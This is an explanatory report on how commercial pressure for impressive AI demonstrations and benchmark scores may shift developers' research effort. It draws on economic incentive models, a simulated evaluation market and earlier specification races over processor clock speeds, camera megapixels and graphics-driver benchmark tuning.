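# Commercial pressure for impressive AI demonstrations and its effect on capability research

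## What counts as a demonstration and who pays for it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish results meant to impress outsiders, such as a record score on a test, a filmed conversation with a new model, or the solution to a famous mathematical problem. These results help them raise money, win customers and recruit staff. They may also change the research itself. If investors and buyers respond to what they can see, a developer has a reason to devote staff and computing power to abilities that show well in public. It has less reason to work on reliability or safety, which outsiders can observe only after months of use or through an audit. How far developers have actually changed their research in response must be established from evidence.

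### Terms

A *demonstration* is a result that a developer shows to outsiders to persuade them that a system is capable. Examples include a video of a chatbot planning a holiday and booking the train, and a chart that places a new model above its rivals. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. For example, a benchmark might consist of a thousand school mathematics questions with an answer key. Every model answers all the questions, and a program calculates the percentage each model got right. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score or by users' votes. On a voting leaderboard, a visitor types a question, two unnamed chatbots reply, and the visitor picks the better reply. The ranking is based on many thousands of these choices.

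A *visible capability* is an ability that outsiders can check or admire quickly, before they depend on the system. Anyone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem can judge the poem within a minute. A *hidden quality* shows only in long use or under audit. Examples are reliability and calibration, which is the match between how sure a system sounds and how often it is right. An AI bookkeeper that files two hundred invoices correctly and then invents a supplier has a reliability problem that a short trial would miss. Whether a property is visible or hidden depends as much on the observer's time and access as on the property itself, so a bank that tries the bookkeeper for three months will see things that a newspaper reader cannot.

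Complaints about AI demonstrations often conflate three problems. A demonstration can be false, as when a company films a person typing the answers and presents them as the model's. It can be true but unrepresentative, as when a model produces a clip on the fortieth attempt and the company shows only that one. *Selective disclosure*, which means running many tests and publishing only the favourable results, leads to demonstrations of this kind. Finally, a demonstration can be true and representative but still divert effort from other research. For example, a developer might get a model to reliably solve nine in ten olympiad problems by taking twenty researchers off a project on getting the model to admit when it does not know something. Audits can expose fakery and selective disclosure, but in this case an audit would confirm the score without revealing that the other project had lost its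 staff.

### How shared tests came to organise the field

From 1956 to 1987, AI had no agreed way to measure progress. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a period when theories of intelligence competed without a common standard for settling disputes. In 1987 the major funders, above all the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), began steering the field toward well-specified tasks with numerical scores.

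The Common Task Framework grew out of this. An organiser gives every team the same task and training data, and keeps further examples hidden as a *holdout* so that developers cannot train on them. Each team submits a system, and a program scores every system on the holdout to produce a ranking. A funder can then compare two methods without taking a side on what intelligence is.

*He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that DARPA's 1987 speech-to-text benchmark showed that the most advanced AI of the day could not beat supposedly "dumb" statistical methods. According to the article, this helped to bring on a long "AI winter", when interest waned and funding dried up, which ended in 2012 when an eight-layer neural network soundly beat other programs on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. Lotfi and colleagues put more weight on how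 scores helped the field by making progress visible to its funders. In both accounts, funding followed scores long before anyone sold a chatbot subscription, which weakens a purely commercial explanation of today's habits. Researchers who chased scores when a defence agency was paying might continue to do so without encouragement from investors.

In 1987 the funder chose the test, but a company that announces a model today decides for itself which scores to publish.

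Shared tests can also slow a good idea down. Lotfi and colleagues' main example is machine translation, where researchers had early neural methods by 1997 but statistical methods led until about 2014. New methods had to compete on established tests with systems that had been tuned for years. Lotfi and colleagues concede that benchmarks eventually confirmed the neural approach. It is also hard to say how much of the delay the tests caused, because the computing power and data that neural translation needed arrived late too.

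Later evidence relies on three more terms. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the tendency of a measure to stop measuring what people chose it to measure once it becomes a target. For example, a school that teaches only to the exam raises its marks faster than its pupils' knowledge. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, since developers gather training text from the web, where many benchmarks are available in full. *Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards* trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can mark, adjusting the model toward the attempts that pass. Because a program can score these tasks, they can serve as either benchmarks or training material.

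### The audiences and their money

Investors supply the largest sums. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion in a public offering and began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. The offering was the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It raised nearly five times the company's third-quarter revenue, which was about $17 billion according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has postponed its listing until 2027 and is raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

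A professional investor can study the accounts, call customers and pay engineers to try the models. Members of the public have less information, and they are now an audience for demonstrations too. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for them. They can read the prospectus, but the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate or adequate. More importantly, accounts describe past sales, so someone who wants to know whether the next model will be better than a rival's has little to look at except demonstrations.

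Investors' tastes put more pressure on a developer the more it needs their money. *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (GameBusiness.jp, 2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter. It cannot sustain losses at that rate without new capital. Anthropic has less immediate need for investment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year and positive cash flow from operations of $3.9 billion. (The net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised before the offering, with $131 billion still in hand. But Anthropic also has computing commitments of about $637 billion, which include minimum payments regardless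 of how much capacity it uses (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). It can pay its present bills from sales, but it will need much larger sales or more investment to meet those commitments. Google can pay for its Gemini models out of an established advertising business, so it does not need to convince outside investors of their value.

Business customers are in the best position to check before they pay. A company can test a model on its own documents or code for a few weeks, give a rival's model the same work, and count the errors. In June 2026 the research firm PitchBook (2026) put businesses at 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Nearly 2,000 customers pay the company $1 million or more a year, according to Fried, and many of its customers pay by use and make no multiyear commitment, so they can leave if disappointed, though few seem to. The research firm Sacra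 puts Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what the same customers spent earlier, at about 900%. PitchBook, working before the public filing, had conservatively estimated 140%. Even the lower figure means that customers who had used the product went on to buy more of it. A demonstration may persuade a developer to try a product, but it can hardly account for this increase in spending. Business customers can still miss rare faults, since a trial of a few weeks will not reveal one that appears once in ten thousand uses.

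OpenAI sells to both consumers and businesses. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, after starting the year at about 40% of the total (凤凰网, 2026, *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务*). In November she described the two as equal (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). These statements don't quite agree, but an even split is a fair working figure. Comparing total revenue with Anthropic's needs more care, because Anthropic records the full price when a customer buys through a cloud provider, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

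Consumers can try a chatbot for free, but this is a rather weak check on its quality. A user learns in one sitting whether the replies are quick, fluent and friendly. Most users cannot tell whether a reply about a drug interaction is correct, and may have asked because they lack that knowledge. 杨 reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and a little over 100 million subscribers, so roughly one user in twelve pays. The others have begun to bring in advertising revenue. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that advertising sales reached a yearly pace of $3 billion after a holiday spike, up from $2 billion before it. Advertising revenue depends on attention, which gives OpenAI a further reason to please people at first sight. Anthropic has less at stake with this audience. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of US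 internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

Developers also court recruits, governments and the press, though these audiences bring in less money directly. A researcher weighing a job offer can read a company's papers and talk to its staff, but learns what the company really prioritizes only after joining. Some recruits care most about qualities they can't observe from outside. Anthropic warned in its filing, as Nolan notes, that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they came to think the company was not living up to it. In this case, commercial pressure instead favors safety, or at least the appearance of it. Governments can ask for private access to a model before release, or compel a company to hand over documents, but a legislator without such access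 sees the same charts as everyone else. Reporters can try a product and call an expert, usually within hours, and what they write reaches all the other audiences.

### The claim and its three links

The claim that commercial pressure distorts AI research has three parts: visible wins bring in money, developers therefore move effort toward them, and as a result developers build different capabilities than they otherwise would have. Any one of these can be true while another is false, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for all three.

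If the first link holds, share prices, funding, contracts or job applications should respond more to a demonstration than to an equally valuable improvement that outsiders cannot see. A share price that moves within hours of a public demo is evidence that investors respond to demos, but not that they respond more than they would to a hidden improvement of equal value, because the demo may accurately show that the product is better. Buyers who test first and pay for results are evidence against the link, and Anthropic's revenue suggests that there are many of them.

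The best evidence for the second link would be internal records of how many researchers and how much computing power a developer gave to each aim before and after some visible prize became more valuable. Companies rarely publish these figures, and their announcements are a poor substitute because a celebrated result may have taken a few people a few weeks. Economists have formal models of why effort shifts toward whatever the payer can see, but these models cannot establish that any particular company's effort shifted for that reason. The link would look weak if developers with very different needs for outside capital divided their effort in much the same way, or if effort followed what paying customers use. Legal form may also matter a little. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects,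 and a stated public purpose. This allows it to spend on hidden qualities but does not require any given amount. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" in front of investors. That is one reader's interpretation, but the claim would predict such behaviour.

The third link concerns models that nobody built, so the evidence for it is always indirect. It gains support when systems score highly on a benchmark but much worse on similar questions that cannot have been in their training data, or when test scores rise for years while reliability at ordinary work barely changes. It loses support when scores predict performance in paid work, or when a skill developed for show proves useful elsewhere, as when a model that improves at mathematics also makes fewer mistakes with invoices. A different set of capabilities is also not necessarily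 worse. Lotfi and colleagues recall that graphics processors, which engineers designed to draw moving images quickly, later made it practical to train large neural networks.

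## Economic models of effort spent on what buyers can see

Long before companies sold chatbots, economists described how people shift effort toward whatever earns a reward. Their usual example was an employee whose boss could measure only part of the job. With some adjustments, the same reasoning applies to an AI developer whose investors and customers see only part of its work.

### Measured and unmeasured work

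*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about schools. Some reformers wanted to tie teachers' pay to their pupils' test scores so that teachers would work harder. Opponents replied that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression to drill the basic skills on the test. The standard model of incentive pay supported the reformers because it assumed that each worker had a single task.

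Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled a worker with several tasks. Suppose a teacher puts effort *t*₁ into basic skills and *t*₂ into teaching pupils to think. C(*t*₁, *t*₂) measures the teacher's time and fatigue, and B(*t*₁, *t*₂) measures the benefit to the school. The school can observe only a test score *x*, which equals *t*₁ plus random error. It pays a wage of α*x* + β, where α is a bonus per point and β is a fixed salary. The teacher then chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximize the expected wage minus C(*t*₁, *t*₂).

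The outcome depends on how doing one kind of work affects how tiring the other is. If both draw on the same limited attention, an hour of either is equally tiring, and any bonus for test scores leads the teacher to spend every hour on the test and none on teaching students to think. The school can get both kinds of work only by rewarding them equally, and because it cannot measure the second, it can do so only by paying no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract pays a fixed salary, even to a worker who does not mind risk. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

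When the two kinds of work are less than perfect substitutes, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of each kind of work. C₁₂ measures how much harder an extra unit of one makes it to add to the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each becomes harder on its own. *r* is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the test. In the top line, the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of thinking lessons lost for each unit of drilling gained, so the school should subtract the value of those lessons from the value of the drilling. The result can be negative.

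If C₁₂ is negative, each kind of work makes the other easier, and the school should pay a larger bonus. The same may be true of some AI research. If a model that improves at mathematics also makes fewer mistakes with invoices, rewarding higher reasoning scores also improves reliability somewhat. If reasoning and reliability mainly compete for the same researchers and chips, rewarding one takes resources from the other. The economic model doesn't determine which case applies, which may differ from one pair of abilities to the next.

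A school can choose the bonus it pays teachers, but rewards in the AI market result from the decisions of many investors and buyers, none of whom can put a developer on a fixed salary. Managers can still adjust incentives inside the company. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, with stronger incentives for the first. A developer could similarly make reliability the job of a separate team whose pay does not depend on scores, though market pressure would still influence how large managers made that team.

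### Ten units of effort

Suppose a developer has 10 units of research effort to split between reasoning and reliability, and each unit adds one point of ability. The leading benchmark weights reasoning at 0.7 and reliability at 0.3, but the weights are reversed for what users need.

| Reasoning | Reliability | Benchmark score | User satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
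| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

A developer that splits its effort (8, 2) gets a leaderboard score of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 and a user satisfaction score of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8. A rival that chooses (4, 6) gets 4.6 and 5.4. Both leaderboard scores are accurate, but the rival's is 1.6 points lower even though its users are 1.6 points more satisfied.

In this simple example, a developer paid only for its score would put all 10 units into reasoning. Research usually has diminishing returns, which make a less extreme split better. If ability grows with the square root of effort, the score is highest with about 8.4 units in reasoning, and satisfaction is highest with about 1.6. A developer that earns half its income from each would divide its effort evenly. The distortion therefore depends on how much income follows the score and on how far the benchmark's weights differ from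 users' needs, and it disappears if the weights match those needs.

The example also holds the budget at 10 units, although demonstrations are often meant to raise money. A developer that keeps an 80/20 split needs 14.2 units to satisfy its users as well as the rival does with 10. If high scores bring in 42% more funding, its users are no worse off than the rival's. They would be better off if the developer split the larger budget as the rival does, but it might not have raised that much without the high scores.

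### What buyers can learn, and when

How strongly income depends on the score is partly determined by what buyers can find out for themselves. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished goods by when a buyer learns their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a *search good*, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, and wine as an *experience good*, which the buyer can judge only after opening the bottle. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using it. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

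A chatbot has qualities of all three kinds. A visitor can judge its speed and tone before subscribing. A software team learns over several months whether the chatbot's code is easy to maintain. Someone who takes its tax advice and misses a deduction may never find out. The market is therefore much more likely to reward hidden qualities that buyers eventually discover than those they don't.

Buyers' ignorance seems to matter in older credence markets. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The paper also shows that competition can keep expert sellers honest, provided that customers are alike, that it is costly to get a diagnosis from one seller and treatment from another, and that customers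 can either verify which treatment they received or hold the seller liable for one that was too weak.

These conditions are hard to meet. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) model customers who differ in patience and in the cost of shopping around, neither of which sellers can observe. They find no equilibrium without fraud. AI users differ at least as much as these customers. But a developer can neglect reliability without deceiving anyone, so developers could still put their effort in the wrong place in a market without fraud.

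### Tests that lose information

Where buyers cannot judge for themselves, they rely on tests that someone else has built. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how such tests lose information as AI improves. They write a system's score as

*s* = *q* + ξ + ε/B

Here *q* is the quality the public cares about, ξ is a systematic bias, for example from contamination, ε is random noise, and B is the validity of the benchmark. Halving B quadruples the variance of the noise in the score.

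Validity is a sum over the benchmark's questions. Each question contributes its weight multiplied by φ(θ − *c*) and by (1 − *z*). The function φ is largest when the question's difficulty, θ, equals *c*, the capability of the best current models, because a question that all the leading models get right, or all get wrong, cannot rank them. The term *z*, between 0 and 1, measures how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to its format. Suppose a benchmark starts with 100 equally weighted, unexposed questions whose difficulty equals *c*. Once models master 90 of them, validity falls to a tenth of its starting value and the random error in each score grows tenfold.

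Esposito and Zhang divide the noise by validity, B, so their equation already assumes that lower validity makes scores noisier. Their account of why B falls is more informative. Their treatment of leaks is less satisfactory, because leaked questions can also raise ξ for the developers that trained on them, and the depreciation result holds ξ fixed. This bias may be worse for a buyer than the noise, because noise averages out over many benchmarks, while inflation that favours one developer does not.

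New questions can restore a benchmark's validity, but Esposito and Zhang expect private producers to write too few, because a good benchmark helps regulators, researchers and buyers who never pay for it. Society gains from further investment until the added validity is worth only what it costs, but a producer that captures only a fraction of that value stops earlier. For example, a producer would not write a set of questions that cost 30 and brought benefits of 100 if it could collect only 20 of those benefits.

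Esposito and Zhang also argue that replacement questions cost more as models improve, because only a few experts can write them. Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. More than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance specialists earned, on average, about 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for workers on the hardest quarter of tasks than for those on the easiest quarter. However, a company that sells expert labour benefits from the belief that experts are scarce, and higher pay for difficult tasks does not show that nobody else could write good test questions. Some hard questions also don't need to be written by an expert, such as unsolved mathematics problems, which are already difficult and have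 no solution that a model could have memorized.

In an extension of the model, a developer can also try to influence the benchmark so that questions that suit its system get more weight. It weighs the reward for a higher score against the costs of improving real quality, tuning for the benchmark, and exerting influence. Its incentive to exert influence is stronger when more money depends on the score and when the benchmark's designers are more open to pressure. Esposito and Zhang think developers are more likely to affect which questions or abilities a benchmark includes than to change its numerical weights.

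A developer lobbies for benchmarks that reward what it already does well, whether or not users need it. This influence does not necessarily make a benchmark worse. The (4, 6) developer in the earlier example would gain from a benchmark that weighted reliability at 0.7, and so would users.

Esposito and Zhang recommend that benchmark organisations keep their current questions secret but publish how they choose questions, select experts and check for leaks. Secrecy lowers *z*, and publishing the procedures makes outside influence easier to spot.

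### A simulated market

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests secret questions in a simulated market. The market has six AI developers, an organisation that runs benchmarks, a news outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each run lasts 40 rounds, and each round represents a month. The customers and the news outlet always follow fixed rules. A language model controls the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules control them in others.

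Every developer has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (using tools to complete tasks with many steps). Each of the 13 benchmarks weights these six abilities differently, and so does each group of customers. On average, the benchmarks give reasoning a weight of about 0.26 and coding 0.18, while customers give them 0.18 and 0.13. The benchmarks underweight communication at the start of a run (0.17, against 0.27 among customers) and safety by the end (0.15 against 0.22). The central measure is the gap between a developer's published score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most resemble that benchmark.

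Each month in the simulation, a developer compares its scores with its own predictions, revises its estimate of what each benchmark rewards, and directs research toward those abilities. The benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do, so the developer's abilities grow in a different mix from the one customers need. This happens even though no developer trains on test questions or publishes a false score. The result is the (8, 2) split again, with more abilities and with developers that must infer the weights from their results.

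Dave and colleagues then compared fully public benchmarks with private ones, where developers see only their scores on a holdout. In the runs with a language model, private testing narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in each of the 10 paired runs. In the rule-based version, the gap changed in the same direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

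The clinical reasoning benchmark shows how secrecy can backfire. Its public version gives knowledge a weight of 0.65, but the other benchmarks have led developers to improve reasoning more than knowledge. The private questions give slightly more weight to reasoning, so scores rise although the systems are no better at what medical customers need. In a control condition, Dave and colleagues kept the questions private but left the mix unchanged. The consistent pattern disappeared, so the effect came from the difference in content rather than from secrecy alone.

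Much of this follows from choices Dave and colleagues made before running the simulation. They set the benchmark weights by hand and estimated customers' needs from surveys and other evidence about different professions. In every reported run, they also fixed each developer's research direction at 80% toward what benchmarks reward and 20% toward what customers value. The simulation therefore cannot show that commercial pressure makes developers chase scores, because the researchers built that behavior into it. Some gap is bound to appear when developers pursue weights that differ from customers' needs.

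The results for particular benchmarks also depend on how the simulation is set up and measured. When the starting set included a test of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. When Dave and colleagues measured satisfaction only among customers who care most about safety, 4 of the 13 results changed direction. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it would be reasonable to check on real leaderboards whether private tests can make some scores less informative.

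In the rule-based runs, at least 93% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities with different weights. The abilities themselves were almost the same whether the tests were public or private. Making the tests private barely changed the developers' work, which is unsurprising when 80% of research follows benchmarks in either case. A benchmark organisation that wants to redirect research may have to change what it tests as well as who can see the questions.

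The simulated market also leaves out customers who run private trials before they buy. Dave and colleagues do not know how their results would apply to such customers. This is a large omission because business customers spend a lot.

### Repeat purchase

A polished demonstration may win the first month's subscription, but when customers can leave, later payments depend on their experience with the product. In the ten-unit example, each renewal makes the developer's income depend less on the score and more on satisfaction, so a developer that expects most of its money from renewals should choose something close to the users' preferred split. Anthropic's existing customers have increased their spending, which suggests that the pressure to satisfy users is strong in at least part of the market.

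Repeat purchase protects buyers only from faults they encounter. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, someone who uses a chatbot 100 times a month has about an 11% chance of encountering it in a year. A company that makes a million requests a month will see it about 100 times in the first month, if its staff check the results. Repeat purchase therefore protects large, careful buyers much better than individuals, and it does little for anyone when the quality is a credence good, which buyers cannot judge even after use.

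Frequent releases also weaken developers' incentive to improve qualities that buyers can't see right away, such as reliability. Using records from the research group Epoch AI, Dave and colleagues found that the median leading developer beat its own best score on a given benchmark roughly every three months. A customer who needs six months to judge a model's reliability may by then be judging an old model. Customers also stay with a product they dislike if switching would mean rebuilding their software.

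### Reputation

Reputation can protect people who have never encountered a fault, because they hear from those who have. It also carries over from one model to the next, which partly solves the problem of frequent releases. In one run of the simulation, a critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a single month, and the share had only partly recovered by the end of the run. Dave and colleagues chose the size of the penalty, so the run illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its real strength.

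Reputation works only if someone notices a failure, traces it to the developer and tells others. This is likely when a website crashes, but less so when a medical answer is slightly worse, since the patient might have become ill anyway and the doctor might have asked the wrong question. The developer must also expect to lose more from future damage to its reputation than it gains in the short term, which is doubtful if it must raise money this year to survive. Reputation can also depend on the wrong quality, as when a company admired for its benchmark records has to set more of them to stay admired.

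### Silence as bad news

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to expect voluntary disclosure. Suppose five developers have reliability ratings of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and each can prove its rating at no cost. If all stay silent, buyers assume the average, 70, so the developers rated 90 and 80 gain by publishing. The average of those still silent is now 60, so the developer rated 70 publishes as well. The average then falls to 55, so the developer rated 60 also publishes. Buyers can then infer that the last silent developer has the lowest rating.

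If AI buyers took a developer's silence about a quality as a sign that it was poor, hidden qualities would not stay hidden for long. A developer that published its reasoning scores but said nothing about reliability would in effect be admitting to poor reliability, and would have good reason to improve it.

The argument depends on reliable proof. Developers can agree more easily on how to mark a mathematics question than on how to measure reliability over a month of office work. Someone also has to pay for testing, and Esposito and Zhang explain why private producers may spend too little on it. Selective disclosure further weakens the proof because buyers do not know how much to discount what they see.

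Buyers must also know that the silent developer has a result to hide. A company that has never measured how often its agent fails on week-long tasks can truthfully say that it has no figure. If buyers cannot tell this company from one that measured and disliked the answer, they will treat both the same. A poor performer can then withhold its result without being identified, and it becomes safer not to measure at all. Finally, buyers have to notice what is missing and think worse of the seller for it. Economists have tested whether they do in experiments with real buyers.

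The developer with the most reliable system has the strongest reason to solve these problems. It could pay an independent organisation to build a credible test, publish its own result and invite comparison. But the test would need to be hard to game and to stay informative as models improve. Rivals could also use it to advertise their own progress once they caught up.

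## Consumer technology: specification races and experiments on buyers

Makers of processors, cameras, graphics cards and phones faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. Customers could compare a number on the box in seconds, but learned about heat, picture noise or battery life only after buying the product. Reviewers have measured what some companies gave up to raise that number, so the effect on engineering is easier to trace than in AI research.

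### Clock speed

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second, usually given in gigahertz (GHz, or billions per second). In the 1990s it was the main figure in computer advertisements. Among chips of the same design it is a good guide to performance. Between designs, the amount of work done in each step matters just as much:

instructions per second = clock speed × instructions per step

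A 1.5 GHz chip that completes 0.8 instructions per clock cycle runs 1.2 billion instructions a second. A 1.2 GHz chip that completes 1.1 per cycle runs 1.32 billion, so someone who compares only clock speeds will buy the slower computer.

Intel launched the Pentium 4 in November 2000 at 1.4 and 1.5 GHz. To reach these speeds, its engineers divided the work on each instruction into more, shorter stages. The main sequence had 20 stages, about twice as many as in the Pentium III, and a 2004 version had 31.

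When the processor guesses wrongly which instructions will come next, it must throw away the work in progress, and a longer sequence of stages means more work is lost. Suppose one instruction in 100 causes a wrong guess, each wrong guess wastes as many steps as there are stages, and the processor otherwise completes one instruction per step. A hundred instructions then take 110 steps with 10 stages, 120 with 20 and 131 with 31. To match the 10-stage chip, the 20-stage chip needs a clock about 9% faster and the 31-stage chip needs one about 19% faster. The first Pentium 4s had a much larger clock speed advantage than this, but they also did less work per step for other reasons. On many ordinary programs they were slower than a 1.2 GHz Athlon from Intel's rival AMD.

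The design could still have succeeded if clock speeds had kept rising, and Intel expected it to reach about 10 GHz eventually. Heat prevented this. The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage, and faster clocks usually need higher voltages. If a 20% faster clock requires 10% more voltage, switching power rises by 45%. The smaller transistors of the 2004 version also leaked a lot of current. The fastest Pentium 4s used more than 100 watts and never passed 3.8 GHz.

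In 2004 Intel cancelled the Pentium 4's planned successor and then a 4 GHz Pentium 4, and began to sell its chips under model numbers instead of clock speeds. The Core 2 chips that replaced the Pentium 4 in 2006 ran below 3 GHz but outperformed the 3.8 GHz model and used less power. They descended from the Pentium M, which an Intel team in Israel had designed for laptops. Laptop buyers quickly notice a hot machine or a flat battery, so Intel had a commercial reason to make laptop chips efficient while it pursued clock speed on the desktop.

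Marketing was probably only part of the reason for the Pentium 4's design. Clock speed had risen along with real performance for two decades, so an engineer could have chosen a long sequence of stages in good faith. But the advertised number clearly mattered to sales. In 2001 AMD named a 1.53 GHz chip "1800+" because it expected buyers to undervalue the chip if they saw its true clock speed. The race ended when Intel could no longer raise clock speeds without using too much power, not because buyers had learned to ignore the number.

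### Megapixels

A megapixel is one million light-sensitive points on a camera's sensor. The count limits how much detail a picture can hold, but detail grows more slowly than the count. Doubling from 2 to 4 megapixels adds only about 41% more points along each side of the picture. A 6 × 4 inch print at 300 dots per inch uses about 2.2 million pixels, so by the mid-2000s most new cameras already had more pixels than a family needed for album prints.

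Compact cameras have small sensors, and fitting in more pixels makes each one smaller. A pixel that collects *N* particles of light has a random error of about √*N*, so its signal is about √*N* times as large as its noise. With 10,000 particles the ratio is 100 to 1. If the manufacturer doubles the number of pixels on the same sensor, each pixel collects 5,000 and the ratio falls to about 71 to 1. Dim scenes then look grainier when enlarged. Software can recover most of this loss by averaging neighbouring pixels, so ordinary prints are affected less. But the electronics add noise each time they read a pixel, files are larger, and the extra pixels are wasted if the lens is not sharp enough.

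Some manufacturers stopped competing on megapixels. Canon replaced its 14.7-megapixel PowerShot G10 with the 10-megapixel G11 in 2009 and promoted the new camera's better low-light pictures. Apple kept the main iPhone camera at 12 megapixels from 2015 to 2021 while it improved the sensor, lens and software. Meanwhile, phones had taken most of the compact camera market because people always carried them.

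The race later resumed in phones. Samsung has sold models with 108 and 200 megapixels, which normally merge groups of neighbouring pixels into a picture of about 12 megapixels. Users can have full detail in bright light and less noise in dim light. Combining pixels made high pixel counts useful, but a buyer who compared 200 with 12 would still greatly overestimate the difference.

### Graphics drivers that recognised the test

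Clock speeds and pixel counts were accurate, but some graphics companies wrote software that behaved differently during tests. A graphics card relies on a driver, a program that passes a game's drawing instructions to the chip. In 2001 reviewers commonly compared cards by how many frames per second they drew in the shooting game *Quake III Arena*. The website HardOCP changed every "Quake" in the game's program file to "Quack" and ran it on a card made by ATI. The renamed game ran about 15% slower on the same computer, according to Neowin's *ATI drivers geared for Quake 3*.

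ATI's driver had recognised the game by name and reduced the quality of its textures, the images that cover surfaces in a scene. The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) defended the company, arguing that many players made the same trade of quality for speed in the game's own settings, and that the loss was hard to see without enlarging a screenshot to four times its normal size. The article blamed reviewers for depending on one game and on frame rates. The defence is fair for *Quake III* players but weaker for buyers who used the *Quake III* result to predict how the card would run other games, where the driver would not make the same adjustment. ATI also told nobody about the change until challenged.

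By mid-November ATI had a new driver. Lal Shimpi (2001), in *ATI's Radeon 8500*, found that with this driver ATI's card matched the picture quality of Nvidia's competing card, and that their speeds differed by less than 4%. ATI said its other improvements for *Quake III* worked in every game built on the same underlying software, and its card also came within 3% of Nvidia's speed in one of those games, *Wolfenstein*. Some of ATI's work for a popular test therefore also helped players of other games.

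In 2003, an Nvidia driver recognised a scene in 3DMark03, a benchmark that draws game-like scenes, and skipped the parts that the standard camera never showed. Futuremark, which made the benchmark, described 3DMark scores as perhaps the most influential measure of PC performance. Members of its testing programme had a special version that let them move the camera freely. When they moved it off its usual path on Nvidia hardware, they saw smeared stars and a sky that stopped abruptly just outside the normal view.

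Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) identified eight such mechanisms. One replaced the code that drew water with a less demanding version, which more than doubled the early frame rate on some computers. Futuremark then made trivial changes to the benchmark, such as swapping two storage locations in the code, so that the driver no longer recognised it. This was done without changing the work of drawing each scene. The score of Nvidia's GeForceFX 5900 Ultra fell from 5,806 to 4,679, so the original score was 24.1% too high. ATI's Radeon 9800 Pro lost 1.9%, almost all of it in one scene. ATI admitted tuning its driver for the test and promised to remove the changes, as The Register's *ATI admits it ‘optimised’ drivers for 3DMark 03* reported.

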